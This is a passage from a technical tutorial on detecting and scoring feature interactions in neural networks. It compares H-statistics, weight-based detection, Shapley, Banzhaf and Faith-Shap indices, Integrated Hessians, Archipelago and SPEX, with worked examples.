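| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 10x₃ + 0.01x₁x₂ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0004 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 0/0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Squaring first also greatly reduces the computation, because each row needs only one random partner. Each feature and pair of rows requires four forward passes through the network. With 20 features and 500 pairs of rows, that is 40,000 predictions, compared with 10 million for the per-feature H². The estimate will be noisier for the same number of rows, but we can use many more rows.

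Di Cecco applied the statistic to a network that predicts house prices in California. After 15 rounds of ordinary training, the scores were 0.90 for latitude, 0.87 for longitude, 0.66 for the average number of bedrooms and 0.59 for the average number of rooms. The other four features scored 0.09 or less. One would expect latitude and longitude to score high because of their synergy.

However, some of these values may reflect unusual inputs. The average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a few extreme values, and Di Cecco notes that pairs of rows containing them dominate the average. The swapped inputs can also be unrealistic. For example, swapping the latitudes of a row in San Diego and a row in Crescent City, near the Oregon border, puts one house in the Pacific Ocean and the other in Nevada. Only two of the four points are real rows, although Di Cecco describes the penalty as applying only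 where there is data.

The score for latitude doesn't show which features it interacts with. To find out, we can take two features and compute the output with neither swapped, each swapped alone, and both swapped, while the rest keep their values from x. We then take the mixed difference of the four outputs. The formula has one point for each subset of the swapped features, so a pair has four, although Di Cecco calls this an eight-point statistic.

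### Reading interactions from the weights

In 2017 Tsang and colleagues introduced Neural Interaction Detection, which reads interactions directly from a network's weights. It builds on their proof that interacting features must feed into a common hidden unit, and it draws on Garson's algorithm of 1991, which uses weights to measure each feature's influence on the output. The procedure for pairs is:

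1. Train a fully connected network with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. Optionally, add a small separate network for each feature, so that main effects don't have to pass through shared units.
2. For each unit h in the first hidden layer, multiply the absolute values of the weights along every path from the unit to the output, and add up the results. This sum, z_h, is the unit's influence.
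3. At each unit, take the smaller of the two features' absolute weights and multiply it by the unit's influence. Add up the results over all units.

score(i, j) = Σ z_h · min(|w_hi|, |w_hj|)

Suppose a network has two hidden units. The first has weights of 2, 1.5 and 0.1 on features 1, 2 and 3 and an influence of 3. The second has weights of 0, 1 and 1 and an influence of 1. The pair of features 1 and 2 scores 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0 = 4.5, the pair 2 and 3 scores 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 1.3, and the pair 1 and 3 scores 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0 = 0.3.

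Taking the minimum makes the score zero if either feature has no connection to the unit. Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average on ten artificial functions, and the minimum recovered the largest number of true interactions before the first false one. They also approximated a ReLU of two inputs with a quadratic function and found that the coefficient of the product term was nearly proportional to the smaller weight.

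For higher-order interactions, the method sorts the features at each unit by weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on as candidate interactions. A unit with 20 inputs yields 19 candidates instead of about a million. To decide how many candidates to keep, the analyst fits an additive model and adds the highest-ranked interactions one at a time until the model predicts as well as the original network. On the California housing data, latitude and longitude ranked first, which agrees with Di Cecco's scores. Adding pairwise interactions, typically two, closed about 99% of the accuracy gap between the additive model and the full network.

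The method ranks interactions without using predictions. Tsang and colleagues measured how often a truly interacting pair scored higher than a non-interacting one. Over the ten artificial functions, the method averaged 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the H-statistic and 0.87 for Additive Groves, a much slower method that compares models trained with and without an interaction. The H-statistic scores came from RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu's rule-based model, so some of the difference may be due to the model rather than the score. The comparison therefore doesn't show that weights are a better source of interaction scores than predictions.

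The weights alone don't determine whether an interaction occurs. The house-price model in the first section has the term 100 · ReLU(location + size − 1), which scores 100, the same as the mixed difference. If we remove the −1, the ReLU's input is never negative, so the term becomes 100 · (location + size) and the interaction disappears. But the score is still 100, because the formula doesn't include the constant inside the ReLU.

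Interactions can also cancel between units. Tsang and colleagues give the example

ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) − ReLU(−w₁x₁ − w₂x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If the interactions from different hidden units cancel exactly, the result is additive, but the method still reports an interaction because it adds up absolute values. They consider exact cancellation unlikely in a trained network. Partial cancellation seems more plausible, and it would make the score too high. The influence z_h is also only an upper limit on how strongly a unit can affect the output.

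The method also examines only the first hidden layer, and it often mistakes several overlapping pairs, as in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, for one interaction of order three. Correlated features can produce spurious interactions or hide real ones. The optional networks for main effects can absorb a real interaction. In one of the artificial functions, the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²) was close enough to a sum of three single-feature curves that the method largely missed it. The formula is for fully connected networks and doesn't directly apply to the attention layers of a language model.

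### Pairwise scores and higher-order interactions

Low pairwise H-statistics don't rule out higher-order interactions, even though three features can interact only if every pair among them does too. In the function x₁x₂x₃ from the table above, features 1 and 2 have a positive interaction when x₃ is 1 and an equally large negative one when x₃ is −1. Partial dependence averages over x₃ before comparing the features, so the two cancel. All three unnormalised pairwise scores are zero, even though the function consists entirely of an interaction.

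This cancellation depends on the data. If x₃ were 1 in 80% of the rows, its average would be 0.6 and the partial dependence on features 1 and 2 would be 0.6x₁x₂. The three-way interaction would then appear as a pairwise one. A nonzero pairwise H therefore shows that the model isn't additive, but the interaction may also involve other features.

The pairwise version of the quadrilateral statistic avoids the cancellation because it leaves x₃ at its actual value and squares each mixed difference before averaging. For x₁x₂x₃ it gives 4. If it is zero for every pair of features at every possible input, there are no interactions of any order. A positive value, however, can come from either a second-order interaction or a higher-order one.

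Measuring interactions of order three separately requires another formula. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* extends the H-statistic by subtracting everything that the pairs and single features explain:

F_jkl − F_jk − F_jl − F_kl + F_j + F_k + F_l

The H² for three features is the variance of this remainder divided by the variance of F_jkl. With 20 features there are 1,140 groups of three, so an analyst can usually test only a few of them. The total H² offers a cheaper check, because it includes interactions of every order and requires only the one-feature functions. Take

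f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₂x₃

with independent ±1 inputs. The output's variance is 8, and the total H² is 5/8. The only pairwise interaction accounts for 1/8, so the remaining 4/8 must come from the interaction of order three. This subtraction is exact only for independent features, but a large gap between the total and the pairwise scores is still a reason to look further.

Some networks exclude higher-order interactions by design. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) presents a model for insurance pricing that adds up functions of one or two features and then applies an output function. Pairwise scores cover all the interactions in the sum, but may not cover all those in the final prediction. An exponential output function, for instance, turns the sum of effects into a product, which creates higher-order interactions.

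### A snow model with small pairwise scores

Charbonneau, Deck and Schneider (2026), in *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning*, used pairwise scores to argue that a network was mainly additive. The network predicts how fast the reflectivity of snow, or albedo, changes from day to day. Its four inputs are the current albedo, air temperature, snowfall and the height of the sun. The table lists their H values, with the squares added.

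| Pair | H | H² |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and temperature | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| Snowfall and sun | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| Snowfall and temperature | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| Snowfall and albedo | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Albedo and sun | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| Albedo and temperature | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Charbonneau and colleagues conclude that less than 5% of the variance in the predictions comes from interactions, and they then interpret the network through the separate effects of its inputs. But a pairwise H² is a share of the variance of the pair's joint effect, not of the whole prediction. If the inputs were independent, the joint effect couldn't vary more than the prediction does, so 5% would still be an upper limit for each pair. The six values together would then limit all the pairwise interactions to about 6% of the variance of the main effects. On that assumption, there is good evidence that pairwise interactions are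 weak on average.

However, the inputs are correlated, so Charbonneau and colleagues avoided partial dependence when they plotted the separate effects. The standard H-statistic relies on partial dependence, but they report that the H values remained stable when they took the correlations into account.

The larger gap in the argument is that the table doesn't cover interactions of order three and four, which the network's design makes plausible. Besides the four inputs, the network receives two products, albedo times temperature and albedo times snowfall. A hidden unit that combines the second product with temperature can create an interaction of order three. As with x₁x₂x₃, such an interaction can cancel out of every pairwise score, but the total H² would include it. Computing the total H² for a sample of 500 rows and four inputs takes about a million predictions, and this network can make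 millions per second.

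## Computing the interactions behind one prediction

We can learn from a dataset-level score that location and size interact, but not how much the interaction added to the price of one particular house. For that we need a local score. With two features, the local score is the mixed difference. With more features, the mixed difference for two of them can depend on the others. In the garden example from the first section, the mixed difference for location and size is 100 if the house has a garden and 0 otherwise. Most of the methods below average the mixed difference over combinations of the other features, and they differ in the weights they use.

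### The Shapley interaction index

Let T be a coalition of features other than i and j. The mixed difference of i and j in the presence of T is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T + i + j) − v(T + i) − v(T + j) + v(T)

The weights come from the ordinary Shapley value. Suppose we switch the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v at the moment we switch it. To extend this to a pair, we tie i and j together so that they take one place in the order. With d features, there are now d − 1 items to arrange. T is whatever comes before the pair, and we take the mixed difference at that moment. The members of T can come in |T|! orders and the features after the pair in (d − 2 − |T|)! orders, out of (d − 1)! orders in total. The Shapley interaction index is therefore

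Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (d − 2 − |T|)! / (d − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T)

where the sum runs over every coalition T of the other features. For a group of s features, there are d − s + 1 items to arrange, and the group's own mixed difference replaces Δᵢⱼ. In the garden example, the garden comes before the pair half of the time, so the index for location and size is 50.

A simpler version of the same example is the three-feature AND game, in which v is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is 1, for the set of all three features. For any pair, the mixed difference is 0 without the third feature and 1 with it, so the Shapley interaction index is 1/2 for each pair. For a single feature, the index is its Shapley value, 1/3.

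Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, list the properties that Grabisch and Roubens used to derive this index in 1999:

- Linearity: if we add two value functions, their scores add too.
- Symmetry: interchangeable features get the same scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v has no interactions.
- Recursion: a pair's score is the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent.

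Only one index satisfies these properties and also gives single features their Shapley values. The recursion property also makes a score easy to interpret as the amount by which one feature changes another's importance.

However, the scores don't add up to the prediction. In the house example with two features, the Shapley values already add up to the full difference of 250 from the reference price, so adding the pair's score of 100 brings the total to 350. In the AND game, the single and pair scores add up to 2.5 instead of 1. The index is also an average, so positive and negative mixed differences can cancel, as they do for every pair in a three-way XOR.

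### Banzhaf interactions

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every coalition of the other features the same weight:

Bᵢⱼ = (1 / 2^(d − 2)) · Σ Δᵢⱼ(T)

The Banzhaf interaction index is the average mixed difference when we include each of the other features with probability 1/2. It also satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and recursion, with Banzhaf values in place of Shapley values for the single features. It has another property called 2-efficiency, which means that when we merge two features into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of the original two. In the AND game, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and merging two of them gives a feature with a value of 1/2. This property is useful when the choice of features is somewhat arbitrary, for example when a word consists of two tokens. But the Banzhaf scores don't add up to the prediction either, even for single features, whose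 values in the AND game sum to 3/4.

With three features, the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices for a pair are equal. With more, their weights differ, because the Banzhaf index weights every coalition equally and most coalitions are medium-sized, while the Shapley index gives each coalition size the same total weight. For a pure AND rule of ten features, each pair has a Shapley interaction index of 1/9 but a Banzhaf index of 1/256.

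### Shapley-Taylor and the maximum order

Ideally, the scores of all single features and groups add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference output, so that they explain the prediction completely. Tsai and colleagues call this property interaction efficiency. The analyst first chooses a maximum order, which is the size of the largest group that gets a score. It is usually two, because the number of groups grows quickly with their size. If the model contains higher-order interactions, the method has to assign their value to smaller groups. The linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms determine a unique score for single features, the Shapley value, but they allow several ways to score groups.

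Dhamdhere, Agarwal and Sundararajan (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, start again from a random order, but without tying the pair together. T is now the set of features that come before both i and j. At maximum order two, the score of a pair is

STᵢⱼ = (2 / d) · Σ Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(d − 1, |T|)

where C(d − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| features from d − 1. A single feature gets its Möbius coefficient, which is the change in v when we switch that feature alone. In the AND game, the third feature comes before both members of a pair in a third of the orders, so each pair gets 1/3. Each single gets 0, and the six scores add up to 3 · 1/3 + 3 · 0 = 1.

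The table compares the weights for a model with five features, where three others can be present when we measure a pair.

| Share of the total weight, by number of other features present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order two | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

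Shapley-Taylor puts more weight on inputs close to the reference. This suits questions about what happens as information is added to an empty input, but it makes the choice of reference matter more.

Shapley-Taylor scores below the maximum order include nothing from larger interactions. The method divides interactions above the maximum order equally among the groups at that order. Tsai and colleagues object that this favours the largest groups so much that scores at every order become less useful. However, the single-feature scores are easy to interpret, because each is a change in the model's output that one can observe by running the model twice.

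The dummy property applies to the value function, not directly to the network. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that a feature the network ignores always has zero Shapley-Taylor scores with marginal replacement, but conditional replacement can give it credit if it is correlated with other features.

### n-Shapley and Faith-Shap

n-Shapley values, which some software calls k-SII, keep the Shapley interaction index for groups at the maximum order and correct the scores below it. At maximum order two, a pair gets Iᵢⱼ and a single feature gets

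φᵢ − ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ

where φᵢ is its Shapley value and the sum runs over all pairs that contain it. In the AND game this is 1/3 − ½ · (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6. The total is again 1. Bordt and von Luxburg give the general rule, which raises the maximum order one step at a time. At each step, it adds the new groups' indices to the scores of their subsets, multiplied by a Bernoulli number (−1/2 for subsets one feature smaller, 1/6 for subsets two smaller). Going from order two to order three in the AND game gives the three-way interaction 1, each pair 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and each single −1/6 + 1/6 = 0, which are the Möbius coefficients.

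Tsai and colleagues' Faith-Shap instead chooses the scores that best predict v across all coalitions. The prediction g(T) is the sum of the scores of all groups inside T. Faith-Shap minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors, (v(T) − g(T))², and requires g(T) to equal v(T) when T contains no features or all features.

We can solve this by hand for the AND game at maximum order two. By symmetry, every single feature has the same score a and every pair has the same score b. With all three features present, g must equal 1, so 3a + 3b = 1 and b = 1/3 − a. g is then a for a one-feature coalition and 2a + b = a + 1/3 for a two-feature coalition. The true value of both is 0, and the two coalition sizes have equal weight when there are three features, so we minimise a² + (a + 1/3)². The solution is a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

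Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, use a formula from the Faith-Shap paper that avoids solving a regression. For a group S of size s and maximum order ℓ, the score is

m(S) + (−1)^(ℓ − s) · s/(ℓ + s) · C(ℓ, s) · Σ [ C(t − 1, ℓ) / C(t + ℓ − 1, ℓ + s) ] · m(T)

where the sum runs over every coalition T that contains S and has more than ℓ features, and t is the size of T. The first term is the group's Möbius coefficient and the rest is a correction for interactions above the maximum order. If there are none, Faith-Shap returns the Möbius coefficients and predicts v exactly.

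n-Shapley and Faith-Shap agree in the AND game only because it has three features. For an AND rule with four features, at maximum order two, n-Shapley gives pairs 1/3 and singles −1/4, Faith-Shap gives pairs 3/10 and singles −1/5, and Shapley-Taylor gives pairs 1/6 and singles 0. Each set adds up to 1.

The Banzhaf index also has a faithful version, which gives every coalition equal weight in the regression and doesn't require g to be exact anywhere. In the AND game, with a maximum order of two, the constant is 1/8, the coefficient of each single feature is −1/4 and that of each pair is 1/2. The value of g is off by 1/8 for each of the eight coalitions, including the full one, where it is 7/8 instead of 1.

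| Method | Single | Pair | Sum of singles and pairs | Where the three-way interaction goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | Into all scores, with double counting |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 | Into all scores, with double counting |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | Into the pairs only |
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | Into the pairs, with a negative correction to singles |
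| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | Wherever it reduces the weighted error most |
| Faithful Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Wherever it reduces the unweighted error most |

All rows of the table are for the three-feature AND game, with only single features and pairs included. Scores from the methods in the last four rows depend heavily on the maximum order. For example, a single feature's Faith-Shap score in this game is 1/3 at maximum order one, −1/6 at order two and 0 at order three, so a score is hard to interpret without its maximum order.

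Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove that at maximum order two, a feature's Shapley value equals its single score plus half the sum of its pair scores for n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. In the AND game, 0 + ½ · (1/3 + 1/3) and −1/6 + ½ · (1/2 + 1/2) both equal 1/3. The three methods give each feature the same total contribution but attribute different amounts of it to interactions.

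Kim and Lee call Faith-Shap the principled choice when fidelity matters. In the AND game, its squared errors in predicting v sum to 1/6 over the one-feature and two-feature coalitions, half the total for Shapley-Taylor. But it assigns a main effect of −1/6 to a feature that changes nothing on its own, so the negative score does not mean that the feature lowers the output. Faith-Shap scores work best together as a prediction of the model's behaviour, while Shapley-Taylor's single-feature scores are easier to interpret individually.

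### Integrated Hessians

The methods above treat the network as a black box. Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced, uses its derivatives. It builds on Integrated Gradients, a method for single features that moves in a straight line from the reference input r to the actual input x and adds up the slope along the way:

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + a(x − r)) da, for a from 0 to 1

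These contributions add up to f(x) − f(r). Because φᵢ is itself a function of the input, one can apply Integrated Gradients to it and ask how much feature j contributed to the importance of feature i. For two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ) · ∫∫ ab · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (r + ab(x − r)) da db

with a and b both running from 0 to 1. The integral collects the second derivative along the whole path, so it can detect an interaction even if the function is flat at x, as in the XOR network from the first section.

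Integrated Hessians satisfies completeness, meaning that the sum of Γᵢⱼ over all i and j, including i = j, is f(x) − f(r). The diagonal term Γᵢᵢ is the main effect of feature i, equal to φᵢ minus the sum of feature i's interactions with all other features. Each pair appears twice in the sum, as Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ, so it contributes 2Γᵢⱼ in total.

For a ReLU network, one must first replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, as the first section explained:

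SoftPlus(z) = (1/k) · log(1 + e^(kz))

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation doesn't require retraining the network. A larger k makes the approximation closer but concentrates its curvature near the kink, so the calculation needs more points along the path. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of points that grows with k². In practice, about 50 points were enough for most of their problems, and fewer than 300 were enough for all of them. Many language models already use smooth activation functions, so they don't need this replacement.

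Completeness doesn't prevent Integrated Hessians from counting part of an interaction as main effects. In the ReLU formula for house prices from the first section, with location and size varying continuously from 0 to 1, it assigns about 35 of the 250 to the interaction and 215 to the main effects as k grows. The Möbius coefficients are 100 for the interaction and 150 for the main effects. Baniecki and colleagues describe the same problem for f = x₁ + x₁x₂². With both inputs at 1 and a reference of zero, feature 2 has no effect on its own, but Integrated Hessians gives it a main effect of 4/9 and assigns only 4/9 to the interaction, whose full value is 1. This happens because the path changes both features at once, so part of their joint effect looks like curvature in one feature.

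The scores can still rank pairs well. Janizek and colleagues trained networks on five independent features, with a label that was a weighted sum of all ten pairwise interactions, then compared each prediction's scores with the true terms. The rank correlation was 0.991 when the interactions were products, compared with 0.992 for an exact Shapley interaction index. It fell to 0.313 when they were minimums and maximums, compared with 0.271 for the exact index. One likely reason is that a term such as max(x₁, x₂) contains large main effects, which an interaction score should leave out.

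The main advantage of Integrated Hessians is speed with many features. In a test with 500 features and 1,000 inputs, Janizek and colleagues estimated that the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples. Integrated Hessians can compute second derivatives for many pairs in parallel. However, it covers only pairs and requires access to the network's derivatives.

### Archipelago

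Archipelago, from *How does this interaction affect me?* by Tsang and colleagues, first detects which features interact and then computes the total effect of each interacting group. The other methods combine these two tasks.

The detection step computes a pair's mixed difference in only two contexts, once with all other features at their actual values and once with all of them at their reference values:

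strength(i, j) = ½ · [ Δᵢⱼ(all others present)² + Δᵢⱼ(no others present)² ]

The user chooses how many of the strongest pairs to keep. Archipelago then merges pairs that share a feature, so "not–very" and "very–bad" become the group "not very bad". Merging can find larger interactions without testing each group, because every pair of features in a larger interaction also interacts. In the AND game, every pair has a strength of 1/2, so all three features form one group.

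For 20 features, this takes 422 model calls, because many pairs share the same inputs. Archipelago can miss an interaction that appears only when the other features have a mixture of actual and reference values. Suppose location and size interact only if the house has a garden or a garage but not both. If the actual house has both and the reference has neither, both mixed differences are zero and Archipelago misses the pair, whereas the Shapley interaction index gives it a third of the interaction's full value. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases are rare, which is plausible when the reference is a meaningless placeholder but less so when it is a realistic input.

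In a test on four artificial functions of 40 features, Archipelago ranked every interacting pair above every other pair. The competing methods, including estimates of the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices, did little better than chance on three of the functions. Those three contain AND rules, some over 20 features, that suit the two contexts Archipelago uses. An exact Shapley interaction index would also have separated the pairs, but computing it would require evaluating about a trillion coalitions of the 40 features. The test therefore shows that Archipelago is more efficient on rules of this type, but it doesn't show a flaw in the definition of the Shapley indices.

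The attribution step switches a whole group to its actual values, leaves everything else at the reference, and reports the change in the output:

effect(group) = v(group) − v(no features)

If no interactions remain between the groups, their effects add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference output. A group's effect includes the main effects of its features, so it is not an interaction score in the sense used so far. For a big house in a good location, the group's effect is 250 and the interaction score is 100. The two numbers can also have opposite signs. "Bad" and "awful" both lower a review's score, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their mixed difference is positive while their total effect is negative. Tsang and colleagues argue that people reading an explanation expect the negative number.

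Their tests against human annotations reflect this view. For text, they used BERT, a language model, trained to classify sentences from film reviews. People had rated phrases within those sentences on a five-point scale from negative to positive, and Tsang and colleagues correlated each method's phrase scores with these ratings. For images, they used the classifier ResNet152 and photographs in which people had outlined and labelled the objects. They measured how often a segment belonging to the predicted class scored higher than one that didn't, with 0.5 being the rate expected by chance. Both tests used only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores, but they report similar results for other cut-offs.

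| Method | Phrases (correlation) | Image segments (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago's attribution step | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Integrated Gradients, summed over the group | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Removing the group from the full input | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.128 | Not tested |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 | 0.530 |

The bottom three methods measure only the non-additive part of an effect, while the annotators judged the meaning of the whole phrase or object. One would therefore expect these methods to score low on "bad, awful", and their low scores don't show that they measure interactions badly. Archipelago also did clearly better than the methods in the second and third rows, which is a fairer comparison because those methods measure total effects too. However, the annotations record how people understand a sentence or a picture, so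 a correct explanation of a model that classifies reviews for odd reasons could disagree with them. A third test, on single words, compared the scores with the coefficients of a simple linear model instead of human labels. Archipelago again came first, with a correlation of 0.809, and Shapley-Taylor reached 0.754.

### What exact computation costs

Computing an exact Shapley or Banzhaf index requires the values of all 2^d coalitions. For 20 features, that means about a million model calls, which take about three hours per prediction at a hundredth of a second each. Averaging over 100 background examples would take 100 times as long. However, a single run provides all the values needed to compute all of the indices above for every pair.

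In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) evaluated all coalitions only for inputs with up to 25 features, or 34 million coalitions. Computing interaction scores from the coalition values can also be a bottleneck. Kim and Lee found that existing software for exact Faith-Shap built a table with 2^d rows and 2^d columns for d features, or about a trillion entries for 20 features. Their algorithm avoids that table and computes the scores for 20 features in under ten seconds, but it still needs all of the roughly one million coalition values.

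For some models, interaction indices can be computed in polynomial time. In *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025) study models with independent features and indices whose weights depend only on coalition size. They prove that such an index can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the model's average output can. This is possible for linear regression and decision trees but not, under standard assumptions, for logistic regression. Logistic regression is a network with a single sigmoid unit, so the same limit applies to neural networks in general. The Banzhaf index is the simplest case, because including each feature with probability 1/2 amounts to drawing inputs from a modified distribution. A pair's index is then the mixed difference of four average outputs.

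Another option is to compute exact scores for an approximation of the network. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* fits a tensor network, a function built from small connected tables of numbers. Its interactions can be computed quickly. If the tensor network's value for every coalition is within ε of the original model's, its Shapley interaction index for any pair is within 4ε of the original's, because each mixed difference uses four values. For inputs with hundreds of features, most methods instead estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions, which the next section covers.

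### Choosing a method

| Task | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how much one feature changes another's importance | Shapley interaction index | Scores don't add up to the prediction |
| Divide a prediction into main effects and pairs, with main effects that one can check directly | Shapley-Taylor | Main effects depend heavily on the reference input |
| Predict the output when features are removed | Faith-Shap or faithful Banzhaf | Single scores can be negative for features that do nothing alone |
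| Rank pairs among hundreds of numerical inputs | Integrated Hessians | Understates interactions and needs a smooth network |
| Show a reader which words or image regions act together | Archipelago | Doesn't separate the interaction from main effects |

The choice between Faith-Shap and the faithful Banzhaf index depends on which coalitions matter. Faith-Shap suits explaining the actual prediction because it reproduces that prediction exactly. The faithful Banzhaf index suits questions about inputs with about half of the features missing. Thies and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, using 60 to 72 image patches and words as the features.

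When exact values are available, it is worth computing both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap at maximum order two. If the model has no interactions above order two for that input, both methods give each pair its Möbius coefficient, so their pair scores are identical. In the AND game, each pair scores 1/3 under Shapley-Taylor and 1/2 under Faith-Shap. A difference like this shows that the pair scores include effects from interactions above order two, so the analyst should raise the maximum order before interpreting them.

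## Finding interactions in long language-model inputs

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. The number of coalitions has 302 digits, so exact computation is impossible. Even tens of thousands of calls to a large model are expensive, and that is fewer than one call per pair. An analyst therefore has to use shorter inputs or assume something about which interactions matter.

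### Estimating every pair

KernelSHAP-IQ estimates all pairs at once and assumes nothing about which of them matter. It extends KernelSHAP, which finds Shapley values by regression on a sample of coalitions. KernelSHAP-IQ adds a term for each pair. If we measure values from the reference output, the prediction for a coalition T is

v̂(T) = Σ φᵢ − ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ

where the first sum covers the features in T and the second covers the pairs with exactly one member in T. In the house-price example, the Shapley value of a good location is 100 and the interaction is 100. The formula gives 100 − 50 = 50 for a good location alone, which is correct. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, prove that the best weighted fit of this kind yields the Shapley interaction index for pairs. For higher orders, they support the same claim with experiments but have no proof.

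The regression has one unknown for each pair of features, so it has 435 unknowns for 30 features and 4,950 for 100. It generally needs at least as many model calls as unknowns, which limits it to a few dozen features.

### The sparsity assumption

An analyst can manage with far fewer calls if only a few interactions matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that almost all interactions are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones involve only a few words, usually fewer than five. They express both assumptions in terms of Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients:

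F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S)

The sum runs over all coalitions S of the n features. For the house prices, the coefficients are 250 for the empty set, −50 for location, −75 for size and 25 for the pair. These are the average price and the effects around it from the first section. The pair's Banzhaf interaction index is four times its coefficient, or 100, and similar formulas give the other indices.

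Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to small errors than Möbius coefficients, because each one averages over all coalitions. A Möbius coefficient for five features adds and subtracts the values of 32 coalitions, so the errors in those values can build up. According to Kang and colleagues, this buildup made an earlier search for large Möbius coefficients fail in practice.

Some evidence supports sparsity. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that, for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images, about 200 coefficients predicted a model's output as well as a much larger set did. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, reports that language models usually rely on a few salient text segments. It computes interactions only among a small set of these segments, which takes 30 to 50 seconds per input.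 Such a shortlist can leave out a word that matters only in combination with others.

### SPEX

SPEX chooses its masks so that tens of thousands of outputs contain enough information to identify the large coefficients. It has five steps:

1. Give every word a random eight-digit binary label. The labels define 256 masks, each of which removes about half of the words.
2. Run the model on these masks and take the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. This gives 256 totals, each of which adds up the coefficients of many different sets of words. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one of them.
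3. Repeat with shifted masks. Each shift has its own list of words, and it removes the listed words that were present and restores those that were missing. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of words from the list.
4. Use the pattern of signs to work out which words are in the set, and estimate the coefficient.
5. Subtract that coefficient from every total that includes it. This may leave another total with only one large coefficient, so repeat steps 4 and 5 until no more can be found.

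Step 4 is simplest for a single word. If the words are numbered from 0 to 999 in binary, the first list can contain every word whose first digit is 1, the second every word whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten signs then give the word's number. For sets of several words, SPEX takes its lists from a BCH code, an error-correcting code developed for digital communications. The basic decoder identifies the set if the number of words in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. SPEX also uses a version that can correct more errors by retrying the least certain signs.

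Two large coefficients may fall into the same total, so SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent sets of labels. If 100 coefficients are large, each has about a 68% chance of being alone in its total under any one set of labels, and about a 97% chance of being alone under at least one of the three.

For an input of 1,000 words, SPEX uses the original masks and 55 shifts, which requires 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls. At a tenth of a second each, the calls would take 72 minutes one after another, but they can run in parallel because SPEX chooses all the masks in advance.

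Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. For film reviews, they explained the positive-class score of DistilBERT, a small language model, using words as features. The other two datasets test question answering. HotpotQA requires combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles, and they used sentences as features. DROP requires operations such as counting and sorting, and they used words. For both, they explained how likely a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was to produce its original answer.

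They measured faithfulness as R² on 10,000 new random masks. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The last column of the table shows what share of a linear model's unexplained variance SPEX explained, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Input | Model calls | Coefficients found | Linear R² | SPEX R² | Share of the rest explained |
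|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 370 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 150 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 78% |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 114 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 51% |
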